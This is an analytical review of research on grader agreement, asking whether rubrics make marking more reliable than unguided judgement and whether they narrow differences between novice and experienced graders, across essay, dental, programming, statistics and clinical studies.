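Starch then checked whether differences between schools caused the disagreement. Ten instructors of first-year English at the University of Wisconsin marked the same ten final papers. The weakest paper got 20 from one instructor and 68 from another. On average a mark lay 5.3 points from the mean for its paper, almost as far as the 5.4 points for the English papers that high-school teachers had marked at 142 schools. When Starch corrected for each instructor's overall severity, the figure fell to 4.3. He also had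 teachers re-mark their own papers without seeing their first marks, and estimated that 1.75 of those 4.3 points came from teachers' inability to tell small differences in quality apart. He attributed the remaining 2.55 points, the largest share, to teachers giving different credit or penalties for the same things.

Starch calculated these shares by subtracting average deviations, which don't add up the way variances do. An analysis of variance on his hundred marks gives variances of 117 for the work, 27 for severity and 43 for noise. Severity therefore made up nearly 40% of the error, about twice the share his subtraction implies. The absolute-agreement ICC for a single instructor is 117/187, or 0.63, which is respectable for people with no common guide, but it falls to 0.45 without one very weak paper.

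Unguided graders can agree much less than this. Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, had 53 readers grade 300 papers by first-year college students on a nine-point scale. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives, and the researchers deliberately let them use their own standards. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received at least seven. With so many readers, a few unusual ones can greatly widen the range of grades, so the median correlation between two readers, 0.31, is a more useful figure. If that is the reliability of one reader, averaging two readers gives 0.47, and it takes nine to reach 0.80.

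A rubric could remove only part of this disagreement. Diederich and colleagues attributed more than half of the variability in the grades to random variation or the personal preferences of individual readers. In the rest they found a core of agreement on general merit and five "schools of thought" about what matters in writing, which Haswell and Elliot's annotated bibliography *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985* (2019) lists as ideas, form, flavour, mechanics and wording. Fixed criteria and weights can settle how much ideas count against mechanics, but they do much less to stop a reader from giving the same paper a different grade on another day.

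### What the reviews concluded

Later papers often cite Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby's 2007 review of 75 studies as evidence that rubrics improve agreement. But according to the summary in *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (Messer, Brown and colleagues, 2025), the review concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable if they are analytic, specific to the topic, and accompanied by example answers or training for the graders. A general-purpose rubric used without example answers or training meets at most the first of these conditions.

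Reddy and Andrade's 2010 review covered 20 articles on rubrics in higher education. According to Messer and colleagues, Reddy and Andrade held that a well-designed rubric should reduce inconsistency, but they found ample evidence that assessors disagreed while using rubrics, and they stressed training.

Neither conclusion gives the size of the gain over unguided judgement, and many studies could not have measured it because all their graders had a rubric. In one that Messer and colleagues describe, Hicks and Diefes-Dux compared undergraduate assistants' marks with a course leader's marks on 172 submissions of engineering assignments. Most criteria had four levels, and the assistants matched the course leader 49.4% of the time. No group graded the same assignments without a rubric, so it is unclear whether the rubric raised agreement.

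The choice of measure also makes the effect of a rubric hard to estimate. Rezaei and Lovorn observed that the few researchers who had studied the reliability of rubrics mostly reported exact agreement or agreement within one point, probably because these are easy to calculate. Both figures rise when a rubric has few levels. Rezaei and Lovorn also wrote that they had found no study in which a rubric lowered reliability. That is weak reassurance, because few studies include an unguided group, and without one researchers can't tell whether a rubric raised or lowered reliability.

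### Early comparisons with marking by impression

Some researchers tested this directly, starting before the word "rubric" was in use. They compared marking schemes that would now count as analytic rubrics with "general impression" marking, in which teachers gave one mark by their own standards.

Philip Hartog, Edmond Rhodes and Cyril Burt published the first large experiment in Britain in 1936. As Haswell and Elliot describe it, ten experienced teachers marked 75 essays by impression on a 100-point scale. The same teachers then marked another 75 essays, which the researchers judged similar in quality and range, on a weighted scheme covering ideas, vocabulary, grammar and punctuation, sentence structure, spelling and handwriting. The impression marks spread over a wider range, and the marks from the weighted scheme were more generous. Using different essays stopped teachers from remembering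 their first marks, but the comparison depends on the researchers' judgement that the two sets were equally good.

In 1939, B. M. D. Cast studied how 12 teachers marked 40 schoolgirls' compositions. Five of the teachers relied on impression, three on detailed analysis and four on a mixture. Analytic marking separated the candidates best, but impression marking did almost as well. Because the teachers used the methods they already preferred, and only three marked analytically, the study cannot separate the effect of the method from the teachers' own habits.

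Stephen Wiseman reached the opposite conclusion in 1949, after nine years of an entrance examination in Devon in which four teachers read each essay quickly and the examiners averaged their marks. Wiseman, who called himself a confirmed "general impressionist", found impression marking better than analytic marking. He had noticed that the obviously best essay did not always come top when teachers added up marks for its parts. Most rubric studies also leave out the extra time that detailed marking takes. Quick marking, as in Devon, leaves time for more markers, and averaging their marks raises reliability whatever method they use.

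A 1950 comparison by Ann Coward, at the Educational Testing Service in the United States, shows how easily a study's design can determine its result. Graders marked 100 Foreign Service examinations both by impression and analytically. The impression graders used a scale from 1 to 10 and had to place between one and ten papers in each of the lowest and highest categories, with a peak near the middle. The analytic graders had no such rules. Forcing every grader's marks into the same distribution removes most differences in severity, and Haswell and Elliot regard the resulting correlations between the two methods as an artefact of the instructions.

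### Two modern comparisons

Two recent experiments compared a rubric with unguided marking and got opposite results. Bains, Hirkani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of a Novel Grid-Based Dental Rubric as an Effective Assessment Tool*, worked with dental examiners in India, while Rezaei and Lovorn worked with university students in the United States, many of them new teachers.

| | Bains and colleagues | Rezaei and Lovorn |
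|---|---|---|
| Work | 36 cavity preparations in plastic teeth | Two essays written for the experiment |
| Graders | Four, two for each method | More than 300, each using both methods on one essay |
| Preparation | A calibration session | No training on this rubric |
| Scale | 20 marks without the rubric, 15 with it | 100 points both times |
| Order | A separate pair for each method | Rubric always second |
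| Result without rubric | ICC 0.129 | Standard deviation 10.0 to 12.6 |
| Result with rubric | ICC 0.526 | Standard deviation 14.3 to 15.1 |

In a study of dental preparations, 36 second-year students each cut the same type of cavity in the same kind of plastic molar. Two examiners marked all 36 teeth by the traditional glance-and-grade method, looking at each tooth and giving it an overall mark. Two others marked the same teeth with a rubric that covered features such as the outline and depth of the cavity, with three levels for each. All four had taught for at least five years after their master's degrees.

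The absolute-agreement ICC was four times as high with the rubric, but the examiners' marks were no closer together. The standard deviation of the differences between the two examiners' marks was 1.61 out of 20 (8% of the scale) without the rubric and 1.77 out of 15 (12%) with it. The limits of agreement ran from about −14% to 18% of the scale without the rubric and from about −18% to 28% with it.

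The ICC rose because examiners using the rubric gave the teeth a wider spread of marks. The published figures imply that the variation between teeth that both examiners recognised had a standard deviation of only 0.4 marks out of 20 with glance-and-grade, compared with about 1.4 out of 15 with the rubric. The glance-and-grade pair gave most teeth a similar mark and didn't agree on which were better, while the rubric pair found larger differences in quality and partly agreed on them. This helps when the purpose is to rank students or tell them what to improve. It helps less when a student is close to the pass mark, because with about five criteria of three levels each, a one-level disagreement on one criterion moves the total by roughly a tenth.

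One rubric examiner also marked higher than the other by an average of 0.8 marks out of 15, a statistically significant difference. The glance-and-grade examiners differed by 0.4 out of 20, which could easily have been chance. So even with a calibration session, the rubric did not remove the difference in severity between its two users.

The largest weakness is that a different pair of examiners used each method. If the rubric pair was more careful or more like-minded, their ICC would have been higher whichever method they used. When the examiners marked the teeth again a week later, the rubric pair agreed better with their own earlier marks, with ICCs of 0.57 and 0.60 against 0.27 and 0.40 for the glance-and-grade pair, but that could equally reflect the rubric or the people. With 36 teeth, the estimates are also imprecise. A rough 95% interval for the correlation between examiners runs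 from −0.2 to 0.4 for glance-and-grade and from 0.3 to 0.8 for the rubric. Bains and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the pairs and recommend a crossover design, in which the same examiners use both methods.

In a dental study, Escribano and colleagues found that evaluators of root canal treatments agreed more with an analytic rubric than with a numeric rating scale. Sharaf and colleagues compared glance-and-grade with a rubric for cavities cut in plastic milk teeth, and examiners still varied, both from each other and in their own repeated markings.

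Rezaei and Lovorn wrote two answers to a question about economic globalisation. The first was polished but did not properly answer the question. The second covered every part of the question but contained 20 errors of spelling, grammar and structure. Each participant marked one of the answers out of 100, first without a rubric and then with a five-part analytic rubric. The participants were education students, most of them teachers with two or three years' experience, and business and marketing students.

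The rubric widened the spread of marks in all four of Rezaei and Lovorn's groups, although they had expected it to do the opposite. Averaged over the groups, the variance nearly doubled. Among education students marking the polished essay, for instance, the standard deviation rose from 10.5 to 15.1. If the marks were roughly normally distributed, two graders picked at random from that group would have differed by an average of about 12 points without the rubric and 17 points with it.

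Graders who scored the polished essay high on one criterion tended to score it high on the others, so adding up the five scores did not cancel out their individual quirks. The published standard deviations for the criteria were between 3.2 and 5.1 points. If graders' errors on each criterion had been independent, the total would have had a standard deviation of about 10, but it was 16. This pattern is what one would expect if each grader started from an overall impression and let it influence every score.

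The scores for sources look like the clearest sign of this. The polished essay cited nothing, yet it averaged 8.65 out of 15 on the criterion "support and citation of sources". The essay question did not ask for citations, and a grader could reasonably have given a fluently argued essay some points for "support". But at least one recorded score on this criterion was 22 out of a possible 15, so some graders, or whoever entered the data, paid little attention to the rubric.

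A wider spread might still have been worthwhile if graders had used it to separate good work from bad, as the dental examiners did. But with the rubric, both groups shifted toward the polished essay, which was the wrong direction. Education students scored it 6.8 points above the complete essay without the rubric and 9.5 points above with it. Business students scored the complete essay 5.3 points higher without the rubric and less than a point higher with it.

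The fixed order weakens the experiment. Everyone marked the essay unguided and then marked it again with the rubric, so the second mark reflects the rubric, a second reading and any wish to justify or correct the first mark. The spread may also have widened because teachers share a habit of giving ordinary work marks in the 70s. That habit would make unguided marks look consistent even without agreement about the essay, and it would no longer guide graders once they awarded points criterion by criterion. The participant numbers are also inconsistent, as the text gives 326 but the tables contain 467 marks with the rubric and 356 without it. Still, the spread widened in every group, and by similar amounts in three of the four.

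### When graders share a rubric and still disagree

Programming seems well suited to rubrics because a program either works or doesn't. Messer and colleagues had 28 students at King's College London, from third-year undergraduates to doctoral students, use the original course's rubric to grade Java projects in which first-year students had simulated predators and prey. Twenty-one of the 28 had never graded before. The graders worked in seven groups of four, and every member of a group graded the same 40 projects. They gave separate letter grades, from F to A++, for correctness, elegance, readability and documentation.

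Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.22 for correctness, 0.10 for elegance, 0.05 for readability and 0.06 for documentation. Even the group that agreed best on correctness reached only 0.45. Gwet's AC2 was much higher, with averages from 0.59 to 0.64. The two coefficients differ because only about one grade in ten was below a B−. Graders who nearly always award an A or a B will often give similar grades, which raises AC2. Alpha is low because they hardly agreed on which projects deserved an A. Alpha is the more relevant figure if the grades are meant to distinguish between students.

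Even in the group with the highest agreement, the four graders gave one project a D, a C−, a B+ and an A+ for correctness. The project completed the basic tasks but opened three windows, one of which did nothing. Two graders penalised this heavily, and two focused instead on the harder tasks the student had attempted. The rubric didn't mention extra windows, and it described the middle grades in vague terms. A project with "some tasks" incomplete matched a D, and one that violated "minor details" matched a C. Agreement was highest for F and D−, where the failures were obvious, and lowest from C− to B+.

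Part of the disagreement came from the experiment itself. Another project got grades from A+ to F because anonymisation had accidentally added files that stopped some programs from running. The researchers told graders to delete the files, but some may not have.

Each grader also graded one project twice without being told. Of the 22 who did not notice, only one gave it the same four grades both times, and the correctness grade changed by an average of 1.8 steps, almost the difference between a B+ and a B−. The estimate is imprecise because each grader had only one repeated project, but graders this inconsistent will also disagree with each other, whatever rubric they use.

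The study had no unguided group, so it can't directly show how much the rubric helped, but its results put a rough upper limit on the gain. Chance agreement gives an alpha of zero, and systematic disagreement can push it only somewhat lower, so graders who reach 0.05 with a rubric can't have gained much from it. The rubric probably barely improved these graders' agreement on readability and documentation. It may have raised their agreement on correctness by up to about 0.2.

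### What a fair comparison needs

A school that wanted to know whether a rubric would help 40 teachers to agree on essays could run the following experiment:

1. All 40 teachers mark the same 30 essays by their own standards, using the scale that the rubric will use.
2. The school picks 20 of them at random to receive the rubric, and gives the others the same amount of time to prepare without it.
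3. All 40 mark a second set of 30 essays, again on the same scale.
4. The school compares how much agreement changed in the two groups.

Assigning graders at random deals with the problem in the dental study, since careful and careless graders are equally likely to get the rubric. It works only with enough graders, because if each method has two, as in the dental study, one unusual person can decide the result. The experiment also needs a good number of essays. Rezaei and Lovorn had hundreds of graders, but each marked a single essay, so nobody could calculate an ICC or check whether the graders ranked the essays alike.

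A fair comparison requires graders with a rubric and graders without one to mark the same essays, since dropping one of Starch's ten papers moved the intraclass correlation (ICC) from 0.63 to 0.45. Both groups must also use the same scale, because a shorter one changes the agreement coefficients by itself. Any rules about how many high or low marks to give should apply to both groups.

The first round of marking shows how well each group agreed before anyone saw the rubric. It also helps separate the rubric's effect from the ways graders change as they mark, through practice, fatigue and comparison with the essays they have just read. A design that always puts the rubric second mixes its effect with those changes. In the experiment above, the unguided group goes through the same changes, so the school can subtract them.

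The usual alternative is a crossover with counterbalanced order, in which half of the graders use the rubric first and the other half mark unguided first. It needs fewer graders because each serves as their own comparison. But those who start with the rubric can't forget it, so they carry its criteria into their "unguided" marking, and the measured difference shrinks. A gap of several weeks helps them forget the essays but not necessarily the criteria. A researcher can check for this carryover by comparing the two groups in the first session only, before anyone has switched.

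If the rubric group also receives example essays and a discussion session, the experiment measures the effect of the whole package, and the rubric on its own may contribute little of the gain. Testing the package makes sense if the school intends to adopt it, but the report has to make clear that the result applies to the whole package. The school should also record how long the marking took. If the rubric doubles the time per essay, the fair comparison is with two unguided teachers marking each essay and averaging their marks, which is close to the choice the Devon examiners made.

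The school should report both an absolute-agreement ICC and the typical gap, in points, between two teachers' marks for the same essay. The ICC shows whether teachers' marks would separate the essays in the same way, and the gap shows how much a student's mark could change with the choice of teacher. In the dental study these measures moved in opposite directions, so reporting only one would have given an incomplete result.

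### How large the effect is

The results above use different measures, but most can be converted into the number of unguided graders whose average mark would be as reliable as the mark of one grader with a rubric. The conversion uses a known formula for how reliability rises as more graders' marks are averaged.

In the dental study, the rubric raised the ICC from 0.129 to 0.526, making one examiner about as reliable as the average of seven or eight glance-and-grade examiners. In the essay study, the rubric nearly doubled the variance of the marks, so the average of two graders using it would vary about as much as the mark of one grader without it. Cast's result fell in between, with analytic marking doing only slightly better than impression marking.

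An average of these figures would mean very little because they come from different tasks, none of the experiments meets all the conditions for a fair comparison, and the largest gain comes from the study with the fewest graders. Jonsson and Svingby's review, the near-tie in Cast's study and the two extra dental comparisons are most consistent with a modest average gain, but these studies can't support a precise value. It is clearer that the effect varies widely and that some rubrics make agreement worse.

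Some of the spread arises because graders who start with very low agreement have more to gain than graders who already share a standard. Starch's instructors reached an ICC of 0.63 without a guide, which is higher than the dental examiners reached with a rubric. Rubrics also differ in how closely they fit the task. Rezaei and Lovorn based theirs on ones already in use at a college of education, and the graders they spoke to found it too broad, while Bains and colleagues wrote theirs for one type of filling, with limits in millimetres. The graders' preparation differed too. The dental examiners had discussed sample teeth together before they started, while almost none of the essay graders had practised with their rubric.

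## Do rubrics bring novice and experienced graders closer together?

The dental examiners who agreed better with a rubric had all taught for at least five years. The essay graders whose marks spread further apart with one were students, many of them in their first years of teaching. Neither experiment compared novices with experienced graders, so neither shows whether a rubric narrows the difference between them. A proper test needs marks for the same work on the same scale from both groups, with and without a rubric. If the gap between the groups is smaller with the rubric, it has brought them closer together.

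Convergence is not the same as everyone agreeing more. Two graders can give different scores because their groups hold different standards, or because individuals scatter around the standard of their own group. Let *D* be the average squared difference between two graders' scores for the same piece. Then

gap² = *D*(novice, experienced) − ½ [*D*(novice, novice) + *D*(experienced, experienced)]

The first term contains both the gap and the scatter. The bracket subtracts the scatter, leaving the typical distance between the two groups' average scores for a piece. The figures below are invented and use a ten-point scale.

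| Average squared difference between | No rubric | Rubric 1 | Rubric 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two novices | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Two experienced graders | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A novice and an experienced grader | 5 | 1.75 | 2.75 |
| Gap between the groups, in points | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

Both rubrics improve agreement between graders in every kind of pair, but only rubric 1 brings the average scores of novice and experienced graders closer together. With rubric 2, a novice and an experienced grader differ less than before because each grades more consistently, but the two groups' average scores are still 1.4 points apart. A student graded by a novice is therefore still held to a different standard.

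Comparing each group's marks with and without the rubric also shows which group changed. Suppose novices average 7.5 without a rubric and experienced graders average 6. If the rubric takes the novices to 6.2 and leaves the experienced graders at 6, the novices have moved toward them. If both groups end up near 6.8, the gap has closed about as much, but the experienced graders have changed their judgement too.

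Researchers rarely collect all four sets. Most give both groups the same rubric and compare the results, which measures the gap with the rubric but not without it. If such a study finds no difference, the rubric may have closed a gap, or the groups may never have differed.

### Four undergraduates and their instructor

The statistics study by Beckman and colleagues comes closest to the full design. The graders were an experienced instructor and four Penn State undergraduates who had taken an introductory statistics course and helped teach it, but had never graded for it. They scored students' written answers to four questions, such as whether a situation called for statistical inference and how the student would investigate it. All conditions used the same scale of 0, 1 or 2, so differences in scale length could not create a false gain in agreement.

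On the first day the five graders worked out a model solution together, discussed how to apply it, and separately scored answers from 63 students. During the week the undergraduates watched a training webinar, wrote rubrics in pairs and tried out each other's. On the fifth day everyone scored answers from another 63 students with a detailed rubric that the instructor had developed for an earlier research project. Ten weeks later they scored the fifth day's answers again. The table gives each undergraduate's quadratic weighted kappa with the instructor and with their own earlier scores.

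| Undergraduate | Model solution, day 1 | Detailed rubric, day 5 | Detailed rubric, week 10 | With own scores, day 5 and week 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| F | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| G | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| H | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Three of the four undergraduates gained about 0.1 and kept the gain. H, who gained nothing, had taken more advanced statistics courses than the others and had spent a year on another statistics education project. Beckman and colleagues suggest that H may have already understood the material much as the instructor did. If so, the rubric gave the other three an understanding that H already had. But they offered this explanation after seeing the results, and it concerns one person. Each undergraduate's 95% confidence intervals for the first and fifth days also overlap, so the case for a gain depends on the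 fact that three people improved.

Agreement among all five graders rose more clearly, from an AC2 of 0.688 (interval 0.63 to 0.74) on the first day to 0.784 (interval 0.75 to 0.82) on the fifth. This doesn't show that the undergraduates moved closer to the instructor, because only four of the ten pairs of graders include the instructor, and the undergraduates could have raised the figure by agreeing more with each other.

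The kappas with the instructor are a better measure of whether the undergraduates moved closer to the instructor's standard, though they would also rise if the undergraduates had only become more consistent. A grader's self-consistency limits how well they can agree with someone else. If two graders share exactly the same standard, the expected correlation between their scores is the square root of the product of their self-consistencies, and the rule holds roughly for quadratic kappas. The instructor's self-consistency over the ten weeks was 0.82, which gives a limit of about 0.78 for F and H, 0.74 for G and 0.68 for E. By the tenth week F and G had reached their limits, which suggests that they were applying the instructor's standard as well as their own inconsistency allowed. E was still below the limit, at 0.58.

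The same rule explains why G agreed better with the instructor than with G's own earlier scores, a result that Beckman and colleagues found unexpected and attributed to chance. An inconsistent grader who shares a standard with a consistent one should agree better with that grader than with their own earlier scores, because only one of the two sets of scores being compared is erratic, rather than both.

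The study falls short of the four-group test in a few ways. The graders had agreed on a model solution and discussed how to apply it just before the first day's scoring, so those scores probably understate how far apart the five would have been with no guidance. The graders got the detailed rubric after a week of training, and Beckman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the two. The answers scored on the first and fifth days came from different students, and kappa varies with the mix of answers. The study had only one experienced grader, who had written both the questions and the rubric, so it's unclear how much a second instructor would have differed from the first.

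The quality of a rubric may matter as well as its presence. In a midweek exercise, the undergraduates used rubrics that their fellow students had written. H's kappa with the instructor was 0.60, down from 0.72, while E's and F's were 0.54 and 0.63, slightly above where they had started. The instructor scored only about 30 answers with each of these rubrics, so the drop may be noise. But a rubric written by novices could plausibly give a knowledgeable grader worse guidance than the grader's own understanding.

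### Tighter groups that stay apart

Agreement and convergence differed more clearly in a study of essays by learners of English. Two professors of language assessment and two university English teachers each scored the same 20 short placement-test essays with two rubrics, without any training. Both rubrics covered paragraph structure, content, form and vocabulary on a scale from 1 to 4. One was an ordinary analytic rubric, and the other reached the same scores through yes-or-no questions. The order in which the graders used the rubrics was balanced.

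| | Analytic rubric | Binary rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Separation index, the two teachers | 5.91 | 2.37 |
| Separation index, the two professors | 2.07 | 1.02 |
| Professors' lead in exact agreement, in percentage points | 7.5 | 16.2 |
| Difference between the groups' average scores, in points | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The binary rubric brought the two teachers much closer together in severity, and did the same for the two professors. The teachers, the less expert group, moved closer together by more in absolute terms. But the professors' lead over the teachers in exact agreement more than doubled, and the gap between the groups' average scores also grew, with the teachers marking higher.

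Unfamiliarity with the binary rubric may explain some of the widening. None of the four graders had used one before, but the professors knew of the type. One teacher's scores differed significantly between the two rubrics for the first ten essays, but not for the next ten. The teachers also believed that the analytic rubric covered more, although the criteria were the same. A few hours of practice might have reduced the difference.

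The published figures for exact agreement also contradict each other. The results section reports overall exact agreement of 44% for the analytic rubric and 37.3% for the binary one, while the discussion reports 41.2% for the analytic rubric and 46.2% for the binary one. Because the two sets of figures differ on which rubric did better, the professors' widening lead, which comes from the same analysis, is also uncertain. The difference in average scores doesn't depend on those percentages, but it is small, and with two people in each group, one idiosyncratic grader could have produced it. No one graded without a rubric, so the experiment only compares two kinds of guidance, and its "less expert" graders had each taught English for more than ten years.

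### Essay raters with more and less practice

*Do ESL Essay Raters' Evaluation Criteria Change With Experience?* (Barkaoui, 2010) compared 31 experienced raters with 29 novices. All of them scored essays by learners of English both holistically and analytically, and explained each holistic score in writing. Both groups gave the most weight to how well an essay communicated. The novices were more lenient than the experienced raters, and gave more weight to argument and less to accurate language.

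The experienced raters also referred more often to criteria that the rating scale did not list, so a rubric may not give novices everything that experienced graders use. If experienced graders judge partly by unlisted criteria, a novice who follows the rubric faithfully will still differ from them. The two will agree only if the experienced graders give up some of their own criteria or the rubric's author adds them to it. The study compared different people at one point in time, so it can't show that practice caused the difference. Teachers who go on to rate for years may have judged that way from the start.

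Novices may also depend more on which rubric they are given. In another paper from 2010, Barkaoui found that the type of rating scale influenced novices more than experienced raters, though this does not show that any scale closed the gap. In an analysis Barkaoui published in 2011, experienced raters gave exactly the same score as each other 26% of the time, compared with 20% for novices. The novices were also more lenient and less consistent in their own marking.

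Han (2020) found that rater expertise significantly predicted scoring accuracy, and notes that earlier studies, including Barkaoui's, found this especially with holistic scales. Scores seem to depend more on the rater when the rubric gives less detail.

Chamberlain, Francis and Herrick (2026), in *Assessor experience, not rubric type, determines grading reliability in biosciences coursework*, reached the opposite conclusion about the rubric's role. Over four years, two assessors independently scored each undergraduate essay, using a holistic guide for 212 essays and an analytic one for 62. Each assessor gave every essay both an overall score and a set of scores by criterion. The two kinds of score did not differ significantly, regardless of the guide used or the assessor's experience. Experienced assessors' scores agreed more closely with the final awarded grade than those of less experienced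 assessors.

That result is weaker evidence against convergence than the title suggests. An assessor who gives the same essay an overall score and criterion scores forms one impression of it, so the two scores are likely to match. The comparison could therefore miss a real difference between rubrics. The final grade is also a questionable standard, because if experienced assessors had more influence over it than their colleagues, their marks would agree with it better even if they were no better at judging essays. The study is still evidence against any claim that providing either kind of rubric is enough to remove the difference between experienced and inexperienced assessors, since that difference appeared with both.

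Large testing programmes have come closer to eliminating the gap between novice and experienced graders. In *A comparison of newly-trained and experienced raters on a standardized writing assessment* (2016), essay scores from 14 newly trained raters had much the same average, spread and reliability as those from 16 raters with long experience of the same task. But trainees who failed an accuracy test did not go on to score, which screened out the novices most likely to disagree. The similarity therefore reflects selection and training as well as the scoring guide. Training alone seems to help only partly. In *Rater expertise in a second language speaking assessment*, it brought raters' scores closer to reference scores but changed their severity little.

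*Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics* reports mixed findings on whether experienced raters do consistently better than novices. As Sahan (2021) points out, expertise in assessing writing does not necessarily produce reliable scores, and when experienced raters disagree among themselves, novices have no single standard to converge on.

### A structured scale and an overall impression, side by side

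Medical simulations allow a different comparison, because the same raters can score one performance both in detail and as a whole. In *Rating the quality of teamwork*, Freytag, Stroben and colleagues (2019) had seven teams of final-year medical students in Berlin each work through six simulated emergencies. One novice and one expert independently rated each of the 42 performances. The six novices were advanced medical students who tutored in the skills laboratory. The six experts were five doctors and a psychologist, with 3.5 to 10 years of teaching experience. Both groups received the same training, on separate occasions, in the Team Emergency Assessment Measure (TEAM). This form has 11 items on leadership, teamwork and task management, each scored from 0 to 4, and ends with an overall rating from 1 to 10.

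Novices and experts agreed moderately well on the sum of the items (ICC 0.66). In three quarters of cases, they also agreed on which teams were among the two best and two worst for a given emergency. The novices were more generous on both measures.

| | Novices | Experts | Gap as share of the scale | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of 11 items (0–44) | 30.4 | 27.0 | 8% | 0.40 |
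| Overall rating (1–10) | 7.1 | 6.1 | 11% | 0.57 |

The gap in the overall rating was statistically significant (*p* = 0.02) and the gap in the sum was not (*p* = 0.08). This doesn't show that the structured items removed the difference and the overall impression brought it back. The gap in the sum is about 70% as large as the gap in the overall rating, and with 42 performances, a difference of that size between the two gaps could be chance.

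The significance test also treated the two groups' ratings as if they came from different performances. A paired test would account for a novice and an expert having watched the same team. From the published standard deviations and the ICC, the differences between paired sums should have a standard deviation of about 7 points. An average difference of 3.4 points over 42 pairs is then about three standard errors, which would normally count as significant. This estimate is rough because it ignores that only 12 people produced all the ratings, but it suggests that the novices were more lenient on the structured items too.

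Freytag and colleagues also split the variance of the overall rating into its sources. Whether the rater was a novice or an expert accounted for 11% of it, and differences between individual raters within the two groups for only about 1%. Raters within each group were about equally severe, but the two groups kept different baselines after identical training. When Freytag and colleagues standardized each group's scores by its own mean and spread, the two distributions looked very similar. Rubric 2 in the invented table shows the same pattern, a steady gap between two groups that are each internally consistent.

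The form guided the overall rating, since the raters had trained with it and scored its 11 items for the same performance. The overall rating and the form score correlated at 0.90 for experts and 0.85 for novices. A real test would need some raters to give an overall judgement before they had seen the form.

### Observing how people move

On clinical scales that direct raters to specific bodily movements, novices often do about as well as experienced clinicians. In *Reliability of videotaped observational gait analysis in patients with orthopedic impairments* (Brunnekreef, van Uden and colleagues, 2005), ten raters watched videos of 30 patients walking and filled in a form with 12 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the hip extended less than it should. Four were students with no clinical experience of gait problems. Four were physiotherapists with more than ten years in the profession and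 at least five years of using such forms. The last two were the physiotherapists who had designed the form and taught a course on it, which all four experienced raters had taken.

The absolute-agreement ICC was 0.40 among the four students, 0.42 among the experienced physiotherapists and 0.54 between the form's two designers. The designers then agreed on a joint assessment of each patient. The average ICC with that assessment was 0.49 for the students and 0.48 for the physiotherapists, even though the physiotherapists had a decade of practice and had taken a course from the designers.

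Brunnekreef and colleagues conclude that clinical experience appears to increase reliability, but the evidence is thin. It comes largely from the form's two designers, who may have agreed as much because they wrote the form together as because they were experienced. The experienced physiotherapists repeated their own ratings a little more consistently than the students, with an average ICC of 0.63 against 0.57.

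Although their averages were nearly equal, the two groups also differed on single items. The physiotherapists agreed with each other much more than the students did on whether the knee failed to bend early in the step (0.45 against 0.16), while the students agreed more on whether the bend was reduced (0.41 against 0.23). Yes-or-no questions made the two groups about equally reliable on average, but an ICC of about 0.4 still left a good deal of disagreement within each.

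Bastiere, Patoz and colleagues (2026), in *Intra- and Inter-Rater Reliability of Primitive Reflex Assessments in Youth Football Athletes*, found much higher agreement. One experienced examiner and two novices tested 69 young footballers and scored seven reflexes from 0 to 4, such as whether a player's arms moved when the examiner turned the player's head. For the total out of 28, every pair of raters, including those with the expert, reached an ICC between 0.95 and 0.99. On single reflexes the pairwise ICCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.99, so part of the agreement on the total came from small disagreements cancelling out when the seven scores were added.

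The novices had an easier task than the examiner. They scored recordings with a fixed camera position and did not have to position the player, turn the head at the right speed or time the pauses. The gait raters could replay their videos in slow motion as often as they liked. Standardising what graders see may remove much of the need for clinical experience, even before they use a rubric. Bastiere and colleagues also cite work on a movement screen for young athletes, in which ICCs were 0.73 to 0.85 among novices and 0.71 to 0.88 among experts.

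These studies show that novices can match experienced raters under a standard procedure, which is useful to a clinic deciding who may do the rating. They can't show that the procedure closed a gap between the two groups, because none of them had anyone rate without a form.

### What an average gap conceals

Most of these comparisons reduce the difference between novices and experienced graders to one number, an ICC or an average difference in severity. Kim (2026), in *Where Student Teachers Struggle*, looked at where in the grading the difference arises. In Seoul, 161 student teachers who had never marked watched a 97-minute training video with worked examples, then scored three argumentative essays by 14- and 15-year-olds, one weak, one middling and one strong. Their analytic rubric gave ten points each for focus, organisation, audience awareness and language use. Three teachers with at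 least ten years' experience had agreed on reference scores for the essays.

On average, the student teachers were too generous by about half a point per criterion. They gave the weak essay 0.9 points too much per criterion and the middling one 1.4 points too much, but gave the strong one 0.7 points too little. Over the four criteria, the weak essay received roughly 4 points too many out of 40, the middling one 6 too many, and the strong one 3 too few. The strong essay's lead over the weak one was therefore more than 6 points too small. If a school corrected for leniency by taking a fixed amount off every mark, the strong essay's mark, already too low, would fall further.

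The errors also depended on the criterion. The student teachers overrated the weak essay by 3.1 points out of ten on focus, which covers how clearly a writer takes and keeps to a position. They came closest to the experts on organisation for that essay, with a typical error of about one point. They underrated the strong essay most on audience awareness, by 1.6 points. Even with a training video and a rubric that defined focus, they evidently did not learn to judge focus in a weak essay as the experts did.

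Kim's participants fill only one of the four cells, and the reference panel stands in for a second. There are no scores from before the training, so we can't tell how much further from the experts the student teachers would have been without a rubric. The reference scores are also uncertain. When the three teachers scored a larger set of essays independently, the ICC for a single teacher was 0.71, so a fourth experienced teacher would also have differed somewhat from the agreed scores. Each level had only one essay, so a quirk of the weak essay could explain the trouble with focus. The compression of the scale is harder to attribute to one essay because it appears at both ends.

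### Where the gap narrows, and who moves

The best evidence of convergence comes from the short statistics answers, where the instructor's rubric could state in advance nearly everything that made an answer right. The undergraduates who knew least gained from it, while the one who knew most did not. The essay studies offer only weak evidence of convergence. Expertise seems to matter most with holistic scales, so a more detailed rubric may narrow the gap. But Barkaoui's novices agreed with each other less than the experienced raters did, and the student teachers in Seoul misjudged certain qualities at certain levels. On the teamwork scale, a consistent difference in severity remained despite the structured form and shared training.

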